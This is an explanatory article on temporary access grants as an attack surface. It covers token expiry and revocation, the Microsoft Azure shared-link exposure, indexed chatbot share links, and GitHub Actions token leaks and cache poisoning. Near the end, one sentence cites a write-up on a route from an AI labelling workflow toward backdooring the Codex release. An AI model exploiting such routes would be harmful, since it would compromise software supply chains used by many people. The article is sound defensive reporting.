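# Temporary access granted by automated agents as an attack surface

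## How temporary access begins and ends

A temporary grant gives access to a computer system or its data for only a set time, a task or a single action. Its opposite is standing privilege, which an account keeps even when no one is using it. Security teams tend to prefer temporary grants. Some go as far as just-in-time access, where an account receives a privilege only on request and loses it after a set time or task. An attacker who breaks into an idle account then finds little to use.

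Software grants much of this access with no person watching. A build system obtains a token to publish a program, a file-sharing service creates a link, and an identity service activates an administrator's role for an afternoon. Agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions towards a goal, usually using a language model, also request access, and some pass it on to other programs. All of these grants form part of an attack surface, the places where an intruder can try to get in. How much an intruder gains depends a good deal on when the access actually ends, which can be later than its stated expiry time.

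### What a service checks

A service that receives a request has to establish who is asking and whether they are allowed to do what they ask. An identity represents the person or program making the request. A permission is a rule that lets an identity perform a certain action on a certain thing, such as reading one folder. A role is a named set of permissions that an identity can take on and later give up. A session is the period during which the service treats requests as coming from the same identity or role without requiring a new login. With each request, the program sends a token, a string of characters that proves which identity or role it is using.

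A person's permission to use an account and the credentials that let them in can end at different times. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives the example of an employee who leaves a company while holding a role in its cloud account. An administrator may try to withdraw access through the company's login system, but the role's credentials stay valid for the whole session, which can last 12 hours.

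Much of the vocabulary of tokens comes from OAuth 2.0, the internet standard for giving one application limited access to another. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site. Under the older arrangement, she gave the printing service her password. It could then reach everything in her account until she changed the password, which also shut out every other service that used it. Under OAuth, she logs in to an authorization server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there, so the printing service never sees her password. The authorization server issues the printing service an access token, "a string denoting a specific scope, lifetime, and other access attributes". The printing service (the "client") presents the token to the photo site (the "resource server"),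 which validates it and returns the pictures.

The companion standard, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), defines one error for a token that is expired, revoked or malformed, and another for a valid token whose permissions do not cover the request. Neither error covers a valid token used by someone who should not have it. Bearer tokens work for whoever holds them, with no further proof of identity. A thief who copies one can do whatever its rightful holder can, and the resource server cannot tell from the token alone which of them is using it.

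### Four kinds of temporary grant

An authorization server issues the access token, as in the photo example. It often also issues a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client sends only to the authorization server to get new access tokens when old ones expire.

A signed link is a web address that carries its own permission. Its issuer is whoever holds a suitable key to the storage, which may be a single developer or a script. The issuer writes into the address which files it covers, which actions it allows and when it expires, then adds a signature computed from those terms. The storage service uses the signature to authorize the request, according to Microsoft's *Discover shared access signatures*. AWS calls these links presigned URLs, and its *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* describes them as bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt had advised against putting bearer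 tokens in page addresses, as signed links do by design, because browser histories and server logs keep copies of the addresses.

An activated role is a role that an account takes on for one session. The identity service of a cloud provider or company grants the role and issues matching credentials, sometimes only after a colleague or an automatic rule approves. On AWS, the session lasts one hour by default and 12 hours at most, according to AWS's *AssumeRole*.

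Approval of a single action is the least formal of the four. An agent asks to delete a folder or run a program, and a person, or a policy the person has set, approves the request. There may be no token, only a record of the approval in the software that runs the agent. The grant should end when the agent has acted. Its weak point is the check-to-use gap, the time between checking a permission and performing the action, because the facts can change during it. For example, the folder the person agreed to delete may hold different files a minute later.

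### Expiry and revocation

Temporary access can expire at a time fixed when it was granted, or someone can revoke it before then. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* describes both for a customer that lets an outside supplier into its account. The supplier's access expires automatically after the approved period, but the customer can revoke it sooner if the work finishes early or something looks wrong.

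Expiry cuts off a stolen credential even if nobody notices the theft, but someone has to guess the right lifetime in advance. Jones and Hardt recommended one hour or less for bearer tokens in 2012. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) also arrived at one hour in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, while acknowledging that a single threshold is very hard to set. Practice is looser, and the temporary credentials in AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* last from 15 minutes to 36 hours. Even a firm expiry time governs only the start of a request. Amazon's storage service checks the expiry time when a request arrives, so a large download that begins just before a link expires continues past the deadline.

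Revocation is harder because of how a resource server reads a token. Hardt allows for two designs. In one, the token is a handle, an identifier with no meaning of its own, and the resource server queries the authorization server for its meaning every time a client presents it. In the other, the token is self-contained and holds the authorization itself as signed data.

Such a signature commonly relies on a pair of keys. The issuer uses a secret key to compute the signature from the token's contents, and publishes a second key that anyone can use to confirm that the secret key produced this signature for exactly these contents. If a thief changes one digit of the expiry time, the signature no longer matches. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require the contents to include the issuer, the user or client, the intended recipient, the time of issue and the period of validity, among other fields. A resource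 server can therefore check the signature, recipient, time and permissions itself, and serve the request without contacting the issuer, or "phoning home", as the NIST draft calls it. Operators of large services like this design because one issuer can supply many resource servers, some of them in other organisations, without answering a query for each request.

A signed token records only what the issuer had decided at the time of signing. If the issuer decides to withdraw access twenty minutes into a one-hour token, the signature still matches and the token doesn't expire for another forty minutes. The resource server will keep accepting it until then unless it receives some other message. A handle avoids most of this problem because the authorization server can refuse access at the next query, but this requires a query for every request.

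*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the standard for ending a token early, leaves much of this difficulty to whoever builds the system. A client sends the authorization server a token that it no longer needs. The server confirms that the token belongs to that client and invalidates it. Invalidation is supposed to be immediate, but some servers may learn of it later than others. Servers must support revocation for refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends it for access tokens. For self-contained access tokens, it mentions either a back-channel between the authorization server and the resource server, for which no standard existed at the time, or short lifetimes combined with refresh tokens. With short lifetimes, the issuer revokes the refresh token and the next renewal fails, but a stolen access token still works until it expires.

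Lodderstedt and colleagues intended token revocation mainly for cleanup, such as when a user logs out or removes an application, and they state that the specification does not in general aim to counter stolen tokens. The client also has to make the request, and it may be the last party to detect a break-in. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft, would let a security tool ask an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens with one request. Where tokens are self-contained, however, Galluzzo and Regenscheid call it extremely complicated, "if not technically impossible", to revoke every access token derived from one compromised login.

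AWS instead leaves the credential unchanged and changes what it may do, which works because AWS checks permissions at every request. (AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that issued credentials "cannot be revoked", while other pages explain how to revoke them, but both refer to this procedure.) To revoke a role's sessions, an administrator attaches a rule that denies every action to anyone who assumed the role before a set time. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, that time is about 30 seconds in the future, so that the rule also covers sessions obtained while the change is still spreading through Amazon's systems. Legitimate users of the role lose their sessions too, and sometimes their unsaved work.

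### The exposure window

Revocation lag is the time between ordering a revocation and the last request that the service still accepts. It differs from service to service, and researchers have timed it for deleted cloud credentials. Together with expiry it determines the exposure window, the time during which an attacker holds a grant that still works:

W = max(0, min(expiry, revocation + lag) − time of theft)

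The inner min takes whichever end comes first. The outer max keeps the result from going negative when the thief arrives after the grant has ended.

In a hypothetical example, a token is valid from 12:00 to 13:00, and a thief copies it at 12:10. The owner notices and orders a revocation at 12:20. With a lag of 5 minutes, the revocation takes effect at 12:25, before the token expires, so W is 15 minutes. Ten of those minutes passed before the owner noticed the theft, and five passed while the revocation spread. Had the owner noticed only at 12:58, the revocation would have made no difference, because it would have taken effect at 13:03, after the token expired. Revocation also makes no difference if the token is self-contained and no message can recall it. The lag is then infinite, and the thief has access until expiry, for 50 minutes, however quickly the owner reacts.

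The calculation so far assumes that the thief doesn't use the token to obtain another credential. Many services allow this, and the new credential, called a derived credential, may remain valid after the first one ends. Suppose the thief uses the token at 12:15 to open a 12-hour session. The revocation at 12:25 invalidates the token, but the session continues until a quarter past midnight.

| Credential | Thief obtains it | Expiry | Revocation takes hold | Window |
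|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original token | 12:10 | 13:00 | 12:25 | 15 minutes |
| 12-hour session, never revoked | 12:15 | 00:15 | never | 12 hours |
| 12-hour session, revoked at 14:00 with the same lag | 12:15 | 00:15 | 14:05 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Session capped at one hour, never revoked | 12:15 | 13:15 | never | 1 hour |

The formula is correct for each row but covers only that row, so an investigator has to apply it to every credential the thief derived, and to everything derived from those, treating the moment each was issued as its time of theft. The thief's total access lasts from the first theft until the last of these credentials stops working. Here that is 12 hours and 5 minutes if nobody finds the session, though an owner who has seen only the token would estimate 15 minutes.

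The designers of each service decide whether a derived credential ends when its parent does. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard for trading one token for another, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues specify that the trade "does not create a tight linkage between the input and output tokens". They add that passing a revocation from one to the other may be desirable but depends on the system. Cloudflare's *Temporary credentials* describes the strict alternative, in which revoking the parent token immediately stops everything derived from it. AWS does some of each. Its article *Why does the presigned URL for my Amazon S3 bucket expire* explains that a signed link made with a temporary token expires when the token does, even if the link has a later expiry date. A session that one role opens from another role's session is limited to one hour, so the 12-hour session in the example would be impossible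 on AWS if the stolen credential came from a role. That limit leaves the thief much less time, though the thief's session would still outlast the original token.

These windows don't measure what a thief does during them. A thief who can copy a mailbox in ninety seconds hardly needs the rest of a fifteen-minute window. A lasting effect is a change made under a temporary grant that remains after the grant ends, such as a copied file, a deleted backup, altered code, or a new administrator account with standing privilege. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe an attack in which foreign intruders forged tokens with a stolen signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency. The forged tokens stop working once a service no longer trusts the key, but the intruders keep the emails they have already taken.

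## Microsoft's shared storage link, 2020 to 2023

In July 2020, a researcher at Microsoft published some image-recognition models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The instructions included a signed link for downloading the models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The link was due to expire in October 2021, but a new link replaced it then, and the access lasted until June 2023. Anyone who followed the link could reach 38 terabytes of private data as well as the models.

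The fullest account of the case is Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. Wiz, a cloud security company, found the link while scanning the internet for badly configured storage. Microsoft (2023) published a shorter account the same day, 18 September 2023.

### What the link opened

The link gave access to the entire storage account that held the models, including backups of two employees' computers. In those backups, Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 Teams messages from 359 employees. Wiz's researchers told The Stack, a technology news site, that they had scanned only a small portion of the data and that it contained credentials for Azure, Docker and Slack, among others. Any of these credentials could have kept working after the link stopped working. Microsoft concluded that the link exposed no customer data and put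 no other internal services at risk.

Holders of the link could also overwrite and delete files. The GitHub page had instructions for downloading a model file and loading it into a program. The models were in a format that relies on pickle, a method of storing Python objects that can run code when a program opens the file. According to Wiz, an attacker could have put malicious code into every model in the account and infected the computers of people who trusted Microsoft's page. Revoking the link would not have removed the altered models from the account or from the computers of people who had downloaded them.

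Neither company reports that anyone except Wiz used the link, though the Wiz researcher Shir Tamari told TechTarget that practically anyone could have found and exploited it. The lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that none took place. According to Wiz, owners have to turn on detailed logs separately for each account, and by default Azure keeps only aggregated figures on storage use, for up to 93 days, which is less than a tenth of the time the access was open.

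### Two expiry dates

The first link appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, someone changed the expiry to 6 October 2051. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked the link on 24 June. The revoked link stayed on the GitHub page until 7 July.

By Wiz's dates, the storage was accessible for 1,069 days, or perhaps a day less if there was a gap when the links changed. Of those days, 626 came after the original expiry date. Microsoft revoked the link two days after learning of the exposure. Otherwise, the link would have worked for another 28 years. Some press reports understate how long the exposure lasted. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Addresses Misconfigured Token Exposing 38TB of Microsoft Data* (2023) dates the first publication to 5 October 2021, when the first link expired, and so omits more than fourteen months.

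The original link expired on schedule. Neither company explains why the next expiry date was set for 2051, but a plausible reason is that an expired link would break the instructions on the public page, and with a date thirty years away, nobody would have to renew it again.

Microsoft scans all of its public GitHub pages, including past versions, for exposed credentials. It acknowledges that this scan detected the link before Wiz reported it, but Microsoft had wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. GitHub runs a separate scan using a rule that Microsoft supplies, which looked for Azure links to sensitive content such as private keys. After the incident, Microsoft extended that rule to any link with excessive permissions or too long a lifetime.

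### How Azure signs a link

Azure's name for the permission in a signed link is a shared access signature. Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* sets out how to make the type that the researcher used, which works at the level of a whole storage account. The creator chooses these terms:

- the storage services that the link covers, such as file storage or message queues
- the types of resource within them (the service itself, its containers, or single objects such as files)
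- the permitted actions, such as reading, writing, deleting and listing
- the expiry time and, optionally, a start time
- optionally, the internet addresses from which Azure will accept requests
- whether requests must use an encrypted connection

The creator's software combines these terms with the account's name and a version number, then computes a signature from the result using the account key, a secret that controls the whole account. Azure holds the same key. When a request arrives, Azure repeats the calculation and accepts the request only if the signatures match and the terms allow it. The self-contained tokens described earlier can be checked with a published second key, but checking these signatures requires the account key, so anyone who can check one can also make one.

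Changing the expiry date from 2021 to 2051 required a new signature, made with the account key, because the old signature would not have matched the new date.

An account-level link can be made read-only or limited to one kind of storage, but its signed terms don't include the name of a file or folder. It therefore can't give access to public models while excluding private backups held in the same kind of storage in the same account. To share only the models, the researcher would have needed a narrower type of link or a second account. Wiz recommends a dedicated storage account for anything an organisation shares with outsiders, so that a mistake in a link can expose only material meant for sharing.

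### Why the owner has no list

When an employee makes an account-level link through Azure's website, the browser downloads the account key and computes the signature on the employee's own computer. *Delete and ReSAStore*, a study of these links by the security company WithSecure, points out that a program can also do this offline. Creating a link sends no message to Azure, so Azure has nothing to log or list. In guidance quoted by The Stack, Microsoft warns that people with the right privileges can create links "without the knowledge of the owner of the storage account". An administrator who inspects the account will see it marked as private even if such links exist.

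An owner who has turned on logging can find a link once someone uses it, but has no way to find this derived credential before then. Intruders have taken advantage of this. Wiz cites a Microsoft report of attackers who broke into storage accounts and issued themselves powerful links as a way back in.

The same design makes links awkward to revoke. The owner can't delete an individual account-level link because Azure has no record of it. They have to replace the account key, so that the link's signature no longer matches the one Azure computes. This also invalidates every other link signed with the old key, and Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies* adds that it breaks every application using that key. Because the owner can't list the links, they can't tell beforehand who will lose access, which gives them a reason to hesitate when they need to act quickly.

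### Links that are easier to withdraw

Azure offers two designs that avoid replacing the account key. One ties a service-level link to a stored access policy, and the other ties a user delegation link to the identity of the person or program that created it.

| Type of link | What signs it | Longest lifetime | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account-level | Account key | 9,999 years | Replace the account key |
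| Service-level with a stored policy | Account key | Whatever the policy allows | Change or delete the policy |
| User delegation | A temporary key issued to a known identity | 7 days | Revoke the temporary key or remove the creator's role |

A stored policy in Azure holds the start time, expiry time and permissions. The link contains the policy's name, and Azure looks up the terms at every request, much as a resource server looks up a token that is only a handle. The owner can therefore shorten or narrow the access after sending the link. According to Microsoft's *Define a stored access policy*, deleting a policy takes effect immediately, while a new or updated policy may take up to 30 seconds. A container, which is roughly a top-level folder, can have only five policies, so an owner with many recipients has to put several of them under the same policy, and deleting it cuts them all off.

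To make a user delegation link, the creator logs in and asks Azure for a temporary signing key. According to Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS*, the key lasts at most seven days, and a link stops working when its key expires, even if the link's own expiry date is later. The link permits only what its own terms and its creator's permissions both allow, so it permits less if the creator loses a role. Azure keeps temporary copies of keys and role assignments, so a revoked link may keep working for an unstated period. WithSecure found that if an administrator removes the creator's role to stop a link and later restores the role, the link works again.

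A user delegation link lasts at most a week, so it could not have stayed valid until 2051, but the GitHub instructions would have needed a new link every week. Microsoft recommends that every signed link last an hour or less and that clients request a new one when they need it. Researchers won't update a web page every hour, so this advice is practical only where software issues a new link each time someone wants a file.

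Owners can now set a maximum lifetime for links across a whole storage account. According to Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures*, the default setting logs links that exceed the limit but still accepts them, while a stricter setting, Block, refuses them. With a one-day limit, Block would have refused a thirty-year link from the start. It doesn't cover service-level links with a stored policy, however. Azure File Sync, Microsoft's file synchronisation service, also needs links that last at least three days, so an account that uses it can't enforce the recommended one-hour limit.

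### When software makes the links

A person made the link in the Wiz case, but in ordinary use software often makes them. When Microsoft announced user delegation links, it described a typical arrangement in which an application issues time-limited addresses so that a browser or phone can fetch files directly from storage. A program can issue a one-hour link for each download and renew it as often as needed, which removes the main reason for choosing a distant expiry date. However, if the developer's settings include permission to overwrite files, every link the program issues will carry that permission. The same applies to an agent that creates links for its own task.

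In 2023, Trend Micro, another security company, found two links that may be an example. Both led to installers for PC Manager, a Microsoft program for cleaning up and speeding up Windows computers. The links were in different places and opened different storage accounts, one in Azure's China region and one in its global service. Yet both allowed reading, writing, deleting and listing across a whole container, although a download needs only read access, and both expired in March 2024, ten days apart.

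Trend Micro doesn't identify who or what generated them. One expired exactly 180 days after the date in its installer's file name. A release script that sets a fixed lifetime would produce that interval, but a person could also choose 180 days out of habit. The date in the file name was 18 September 2023, the day Microsoft published its account of the Wiz case and its advice to limit links to an hour.

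The first of the two was in the public catalogue of WinGet, Microsoft's tool for installing Windows software. The catalogue had contained over-permissive links to PC Manager since 4 November 2022. Trend Micro calculates that for about ten months an attacker could have replaced every release of the program in a 384-gigabyte container. However, the catalogue lists a hash for each installer, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and WinGet checks the downloaded file against it. A replaced installer would have triggered a warning, although a user who trusted Microsoft might have continued anyway.

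The second link was behind the download button on PC Manager's official website, and Trend Micro considered it the more dangerous one. Some releases of PC Manager update themselves by default, so a malicious version could have spread to computers that already had the program. One obstacle for attackers was that the storage held no certificates for signing a fake installer as Microsoft's. After Trend Micro's report, Microsoft first replaced the link with a read-only one and later sent users to its app store. The read-only link removed the risk of tampering without any change to the link's lifetime, which matters far less than write permission when everyone is supposed to download the file.

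### Links that nobody can guess

People often treat a long, random web address as private because outsiders can't guess it. Anthropic made this argument in July 2026, when search engines turned out to be listing conversations that users of its chatbot, Claude, had shared by link. A spokeswoman said that nobody could guess such a link or find it by chance until the user sent it to someone, according to InternetUA's *Скандал із приватністю. Як приватні бесіди з Claude потрапили в пошуковики* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the BBC's coverage.

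The part about guessing is sound. An Azure signature is 256 bits long and has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. At a billion attempts a second, finding a valid one would take more than 10⁶⁰ years on average. But Wiz and Trend Micro read the links on public pages, so they didn't need to guess. Like any bearer token, a signed link stays secret only if no person or program that handles it exposes it. Trend Micro notes that web proxies, which relay traffic for many companies, may also log these links in readable form.

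Chatbot links work a little differently from Azure's. Each address contains an identifier that the company uses to look up the conversation, so the company can withdraw one link without affecting the others. The software creates the link when a user presses a button, and its designers decide what else happens at that moment. Two cases from 2025 show how much that decision matters.

When a user shared a conversation, OpenAI's ChatGPT created a link and offered a box, unticked by default, to make the conversation "discoverable". A line under the box mentioned web searches. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, reported that Google had indexed more than 4,500 of these conversations, some of them highly personal. OpenAI removed the option by early August 2025, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that it had given people too many opportunities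 to share things by accident. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, thought the confusion was reasonable, though many commentators couldn't see how anyone had misread such a plain choice. To answer correctly, a user had to understand that an address can be impossible to guess and still open to anyone who has it, and that a website can decide whether search engines list its pages. Willison added that users tend to click past such questions, and that hardly anyone sharing a chat would want it on Google.

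Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had no such box and gave no warning. When users pressed "share" to send a conversation to another person or to their own email address, the software automatically published the link on Grok's website, where search engines could find it. Nolan reported that search engines indexed more than 370,000 conversations, including medical questions, business details and at least one password. Two users whom Forbes contacted did not know that their conversations were public. The total is about 80 times ChatGPT's, as one would expect when Grok published every shared conversation and ChatGPT published only those whose users ticked a box. The comparison isn't controlled, however, since nobody has published how many links each service created.

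In the Claude case, Anthropic denied publishing anything and said it had given search engines no directory of shared chats, which suggested that users had posted the links publicly themselves (Horne 2026, *Ever shared a Claude chat?*). If so, one public post by anyone who had received the link was enough to undo the protection of an unguessable address. According to InternetUA, the sharing button warned that anyone with the link could view the chat but didn't mention search engines. TechSpot counted at least 200 conversations in Google's results (*Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details*). The links soon disappeared from Google, but by then people had saved many of the conversations and passed them on. Copies had also turned up in Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo, and it was unclear whether those search engines had removed them.

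## GitHub build tokens that were valid for seconds

GitHub's build system issues each token for one automated job and cancels it when the job ends, unlike Microsoft's storage link, which stayed open for years because someone chose a distant expiry date. In January 2025, a researcher showed that outsiders could use one of these tokens for about two seconds at a time. His program needed no longer than that to write to a project whose code runs inside hundreds of thousands of other projects.

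### One token per job

A repository holds a project's files and their history. GitHub Actions, introduced in 2018, runs tasks automatically when something happens in a repository. For example, it can build and test the program when a programmer proposes a change. The instructions for such a task are called a workflow. A workflow contains one or more jobs, and each job runs on a machine that belongs to GitHub or to the project's owner. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) cites GitHub's figure of 71 million jobs a day.

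A job often has to change the repository, perhaps to label a proposal or publish a release, so it needs a credential. GitHub says it creates a new token at the start of every job, and that the token works only in the repository that contains the workflow. The token expires when the job finishes, or after six hours on GitHub's machines and 24 hours on the owner's if the job is still running. The token for a five-minute job therefore lasts five minutes, and nobody has to guess the right lifetime in advance.

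In the early years, every job's token gave read and write access to almost everything in its repository. Houwing recounts that GitHub made read-only access the default in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories. Older ones kept the broad permissions unless their owners changed the setting.

### Tokens in public files

A workflow can save files from a run, such as a compiled program or a test report. GitHub calls these files artifacts and by default stores them for up to 90 days. In a public repository, anyone can download them.

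Yaron Avital, a researcher at the security company Palo Alto Networks, suspected that some artifacts contained credentials. The company's *ArtiPACKED* (2024) describes the working tokens he found in artifacts from projects owned by Google, Microsoft, AWS and Red Hat, among others. The projects had published these tokens by accident. The standard step that copies a repository onto the job's machine also stores the job token in a hidden folder inside the copy, so that later steps can use it. Some projects saved the whole copy, including the token, as an artifact. Others uploaded logs from a code-checking tool that could record its environment variables, which are the settings and secrets a program receives when it starts.

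At first, Avital couldn't use the job tokens because GitHub released artifacts only after the workflow had finished, and by then it had cancelled the tokens. Then, at users' request, GitHub announced version 4 of the upload feature, which let people download artifacts while the workflow was still running. This removed a delay that had protected careless projects, though probably nobody had designed it for that purpose. GitHub also planned to withdraw version 3 in November 2024, and automated update tools were proposing the switch to one project after another.

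Avital's first attempts still failed by about two seconds, because most jobs end right after uploading their artifacts. He succeeded with Clair, a Red Hat project whose job had more steps after the upload. To avoid doing harm, he only created a branch, a separate line of development in the repository, which requires the same permission as changing the code. He then made his program faster, partly by running it on the same cloud infrastructure as the target jobs, and it worked against dozens of projects. One was a Google package that 1.6 million public projects use directly.

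The projects he contacted fixed the problem quickly. GitHub classed his report as "informational" and left users responsible for securing what they upload.

### The two-second race

Five months after Avital's article, the problem turned up in one of GitHub's own repositories, that of CodeQL, its tool for finding security flaws in code. John Stawinski of the security company Praetorian had built a scanner to look for secrets in artifacts, and within a day it found a job token there, according to Praetorian's *CodeQLEAKED*.

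NVD's *CVE-2025-24362 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains how the token got into the file. From May 2022, the part of CodeQL that reads Kotlin programs logged every environment variable to an intermediate file. A successful run deleted the file, but a failed run in debug mode uploaded it with other debugging material. Until October 2024, the leaked job token was harmless because GitHub cancelled it before anyone could download the file. That month, CodeQL moved to version 4 of the upload feature, and the file could then be downloaded while the token was still valid. *ArtiPACKED* had described this danger two months earlier.

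Few outside projects met all the conditions for the leak. CodeQL's own repository met them routinely because it used a deliberately failing automated test to check that the debug files came out properly, and each run of that test published a live token.

Stawinski studied the log of one run. The upload finished at 17:22:09.888, and the job's last step began 1.023 seconds later, at 17:22:10.911. He noticed that the token kept working for about a second after that. The exposure window was therefore about two seconds, roughly half of which was revocation lag.

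In that time, an attacker had to download a file of about 21 megabytes, find the token inside and use it. The download alone would need a connection of at least 84 megabits per second, which is fast but not unusual. A person clicking through web pages would be too slow, so Stawinski wrote a program that watched the repository, waited for the test to start and then carried out these steps automatically. The test ran about two hours after he launched the program. Before the token stopped working, the program had created a branch, added an empty file to it and attached a tag, a named marker for a particular version of the code.

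Even a slower program might have succeeded eventually, since every run of the test gave it another chance. If each attempt had a one in ten chance of success, twenty independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. Short lifetimes protect against a thief who finds a token in an old file, but much less against software that can wait for the next token and use it immediately.

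### Why the tag mattered

The stolen token had full write permissions, so its holder could change code on unprotected branches, create tags, upload packages and start some other workflows. Creating tags had the widest reach.

Programmers can share a workflow step, called an action, for other projects to use. A project usually refers to an action by a version tag such as "v3", which GitHub looks up each time the workflow runs. The tag points to a commit, a saved version of the code with an identifier computed from its contents. Changing the code produces a different identifier, but the owner can move the tag to another commit. Owners do this routinely so that users of "v3" get the latest fixes without editing their workflows.

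CodeQL's v3 tag could be moved to a different commit. Most organisations switch CodeQL on in their repository settings, and this default setup also fetched its code through the v3 tag, from the repository Stawinski had written to. He discovered this by switching it on in a test repository and reading the logs, having at first assumed that only projects that had added CodeQL's actions by hand were at risk. If an attacker had moved the tag to a malicious commit, every repository with the default setup would have run the attacker's code at its next scan. Users of the default setup couldn't easily have protected themselves by choosing a fixed commit, because the workflow doesn't appear among their files.

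CodeQL has to read a project's source code to scan it, so malicious code in its place could have copied private programs. It could also have taken any secrets available to the same job and, where owners supply their own machines, run inside company networks. Stawinski didn't demonstrate any of this, because he created a new, harmless tag and left v3 alone. The token's permissions and the way the default setup found its code are strong evidence that the larger attack was possible, though an actual attacker might have met obstacles that he didn't.

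Stawinski reported the problem at 15:13 UTC on 22 January 2025. By 18:28, GitHub had confirmed it, disabled the test and proposed a change to stop the uploads. Two days later, GitHub (2025) published a security advisory and a new version of the action that no longer uploaded the database files in debug mode. A later fix stopped CodeQL from logging the complete environment by default. Praetorian called the response one of the fastest it had seen, but it still took more than three hours, and an attacker needed two seconds. Good emergency procedures can prevent more of these windows from opening, but they are too slow to interrupt one that is already open.

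GitHub found no evidence that its platform or systems were compromised. That finding is more convincing than the absence of reported misuse in the Microsoft link case, where detailed logs may not have existed. To change code with the CodeQL token, an attacker would have had to create or alter something in a public repository, as Stawinski's test did, and GitHub could look for such changes.

Two months later, attackers moved tags in a real attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a widely used action that lists which files a proposal changes. Houwing traces the attack to an earlier break-in at another action, which most likely exposed a personal access token belonging to the tj-actions bot. That kind of token doesn't expire when a job ends. According to Jeong's *Complete Guide to GitHub Actions 2026 Security Roadmap*, the attackers pointed all of the version tags for changed-files at malicious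 code, which exposed secrets in workflow logs.

A year later, a group did much the same to Trivy, a security scanner. *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) reports that the attackers stole a token in February 2026, kept their access because the credentials were only partly replaced, and changed most of the version tags on 19 March. Other projects ran the malicious code the next time they used those tags. In both attacks the attackers probably had far longer than two seconds, but moving a tag doesn't take long, and cancelling the token afterwards doesn't undo the change.

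### The token that outlasted its job

Each job also has a second credential, the runtime token, which it uses to manage artifacts and the build cache, where files such as downloaded software libraries are stored for later jobs to reuse. Unlike the job token, the runtime token remained valid for about six hours, even if its job took only a few minutes. Avital took a runtime token from a public artifact and used it to replace that artifact with his own. Any developer or job that later downloaded and ran the file would have run his version.

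Attackers could also get in through the cache. In *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*, the researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) recalls that the runtime token could once write to the cache for the full six hours, long after its job had ended. GitHub told him this was by design, but changed it around the end of 2024. The token is self-contained and still has a six-hour expiry, but it can no longer write to the cache once the job ends. AWS revokes a role's sessions in much the same way.

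The change shortened the time attackers had to plant a file in the cache, but it did not affect files already there. In cache poisoning, an attacker gets code into a job with few permissions and uses it to store an altered file. Later, a job with more permissions loads the file and runs it. The first job may have a read-only token and no secrets, and for years many developers, including Khan, thought such a job was safe.

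Attackers used this method against Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library, in December 2024. Four releases containing a cryptocurrency miner reached PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python software. Houwing explains that the project's own release workflow built the first two from a poisoned cache. The attackers uploaded the other two with a PyPI token that nobody had revoked.

A year later, Khan tested the method on Angular, Google's framework for building websites. He started from a workflow that had existed for one day and could only read the repository, and used it to plant a file in the cache. The next day, long after that job had ended, a scheduled job loaded the file and sent him the access token of Angular's maintenance bot. The token couldn't change Angular's code directly, and Khan described the remaining steps to the main code without carrying them out. Google accepted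 his reasoning and paid him $31,337. He also found that a change to GitHub's storage limits in November 2025 had made cache poisoning easier, because an attacker could now displace legitimate entries within a single run.

AI agents have given attackers new entry points. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes a route from an AI workflow that labelled incoming reports, through a poisoned cache, towards the published package of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

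### What GitHub has changed

In its plans for 2026, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that a workflow's dependencies were not deterministic, so the same instructions could fetch different code on different days. One partial remedy, available since August 2025 according to GitHub, lets administrators block any workflow that refers to an action by tag instead of by its full commit identifier. GitHub was also introducing a second, immutable releases, whose tags nobody can move.

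Fixed identifiers are long and hard to read, and someone has to update them. With lockfiles, which became generally available on 28 October 2026, a workflow keeps its readable tag while a separate file records the exact commit to run, even if the tag moves later. When GitHub announced the preview, it explained that a tag can move after a person has reviewed the workflow, so a later run may execute different code. This is a check-to-use gap, like the one that affects approvals given to coding agents. A lockfile closes it only for workflows that use one. A workflow locked to a malicious commit will keep running that commit, and GitHub warns that locking a dependency doesn't make it safe.

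Until June 2026, every workflow could write to the cache, including workflows that a stranger could trigger by proposing a change or posting a comment. Under the new rule, described in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a workflow that outsiders can trigger may read the cache shared by the main branch but not write to it. This blocks the route Khan took into Angular. It wouldn't stop malicious code that arrived through a moved tag and ran in a trusted workflow, such as one that starts when a maintainer saves a change, because trusted workflows can still write to the cache. In September, GitHub added a setting that can limit their cache access, either for a whole workflow or for a single job. Gooding's *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (2026) links the setting to the technique used in recent break-ins.

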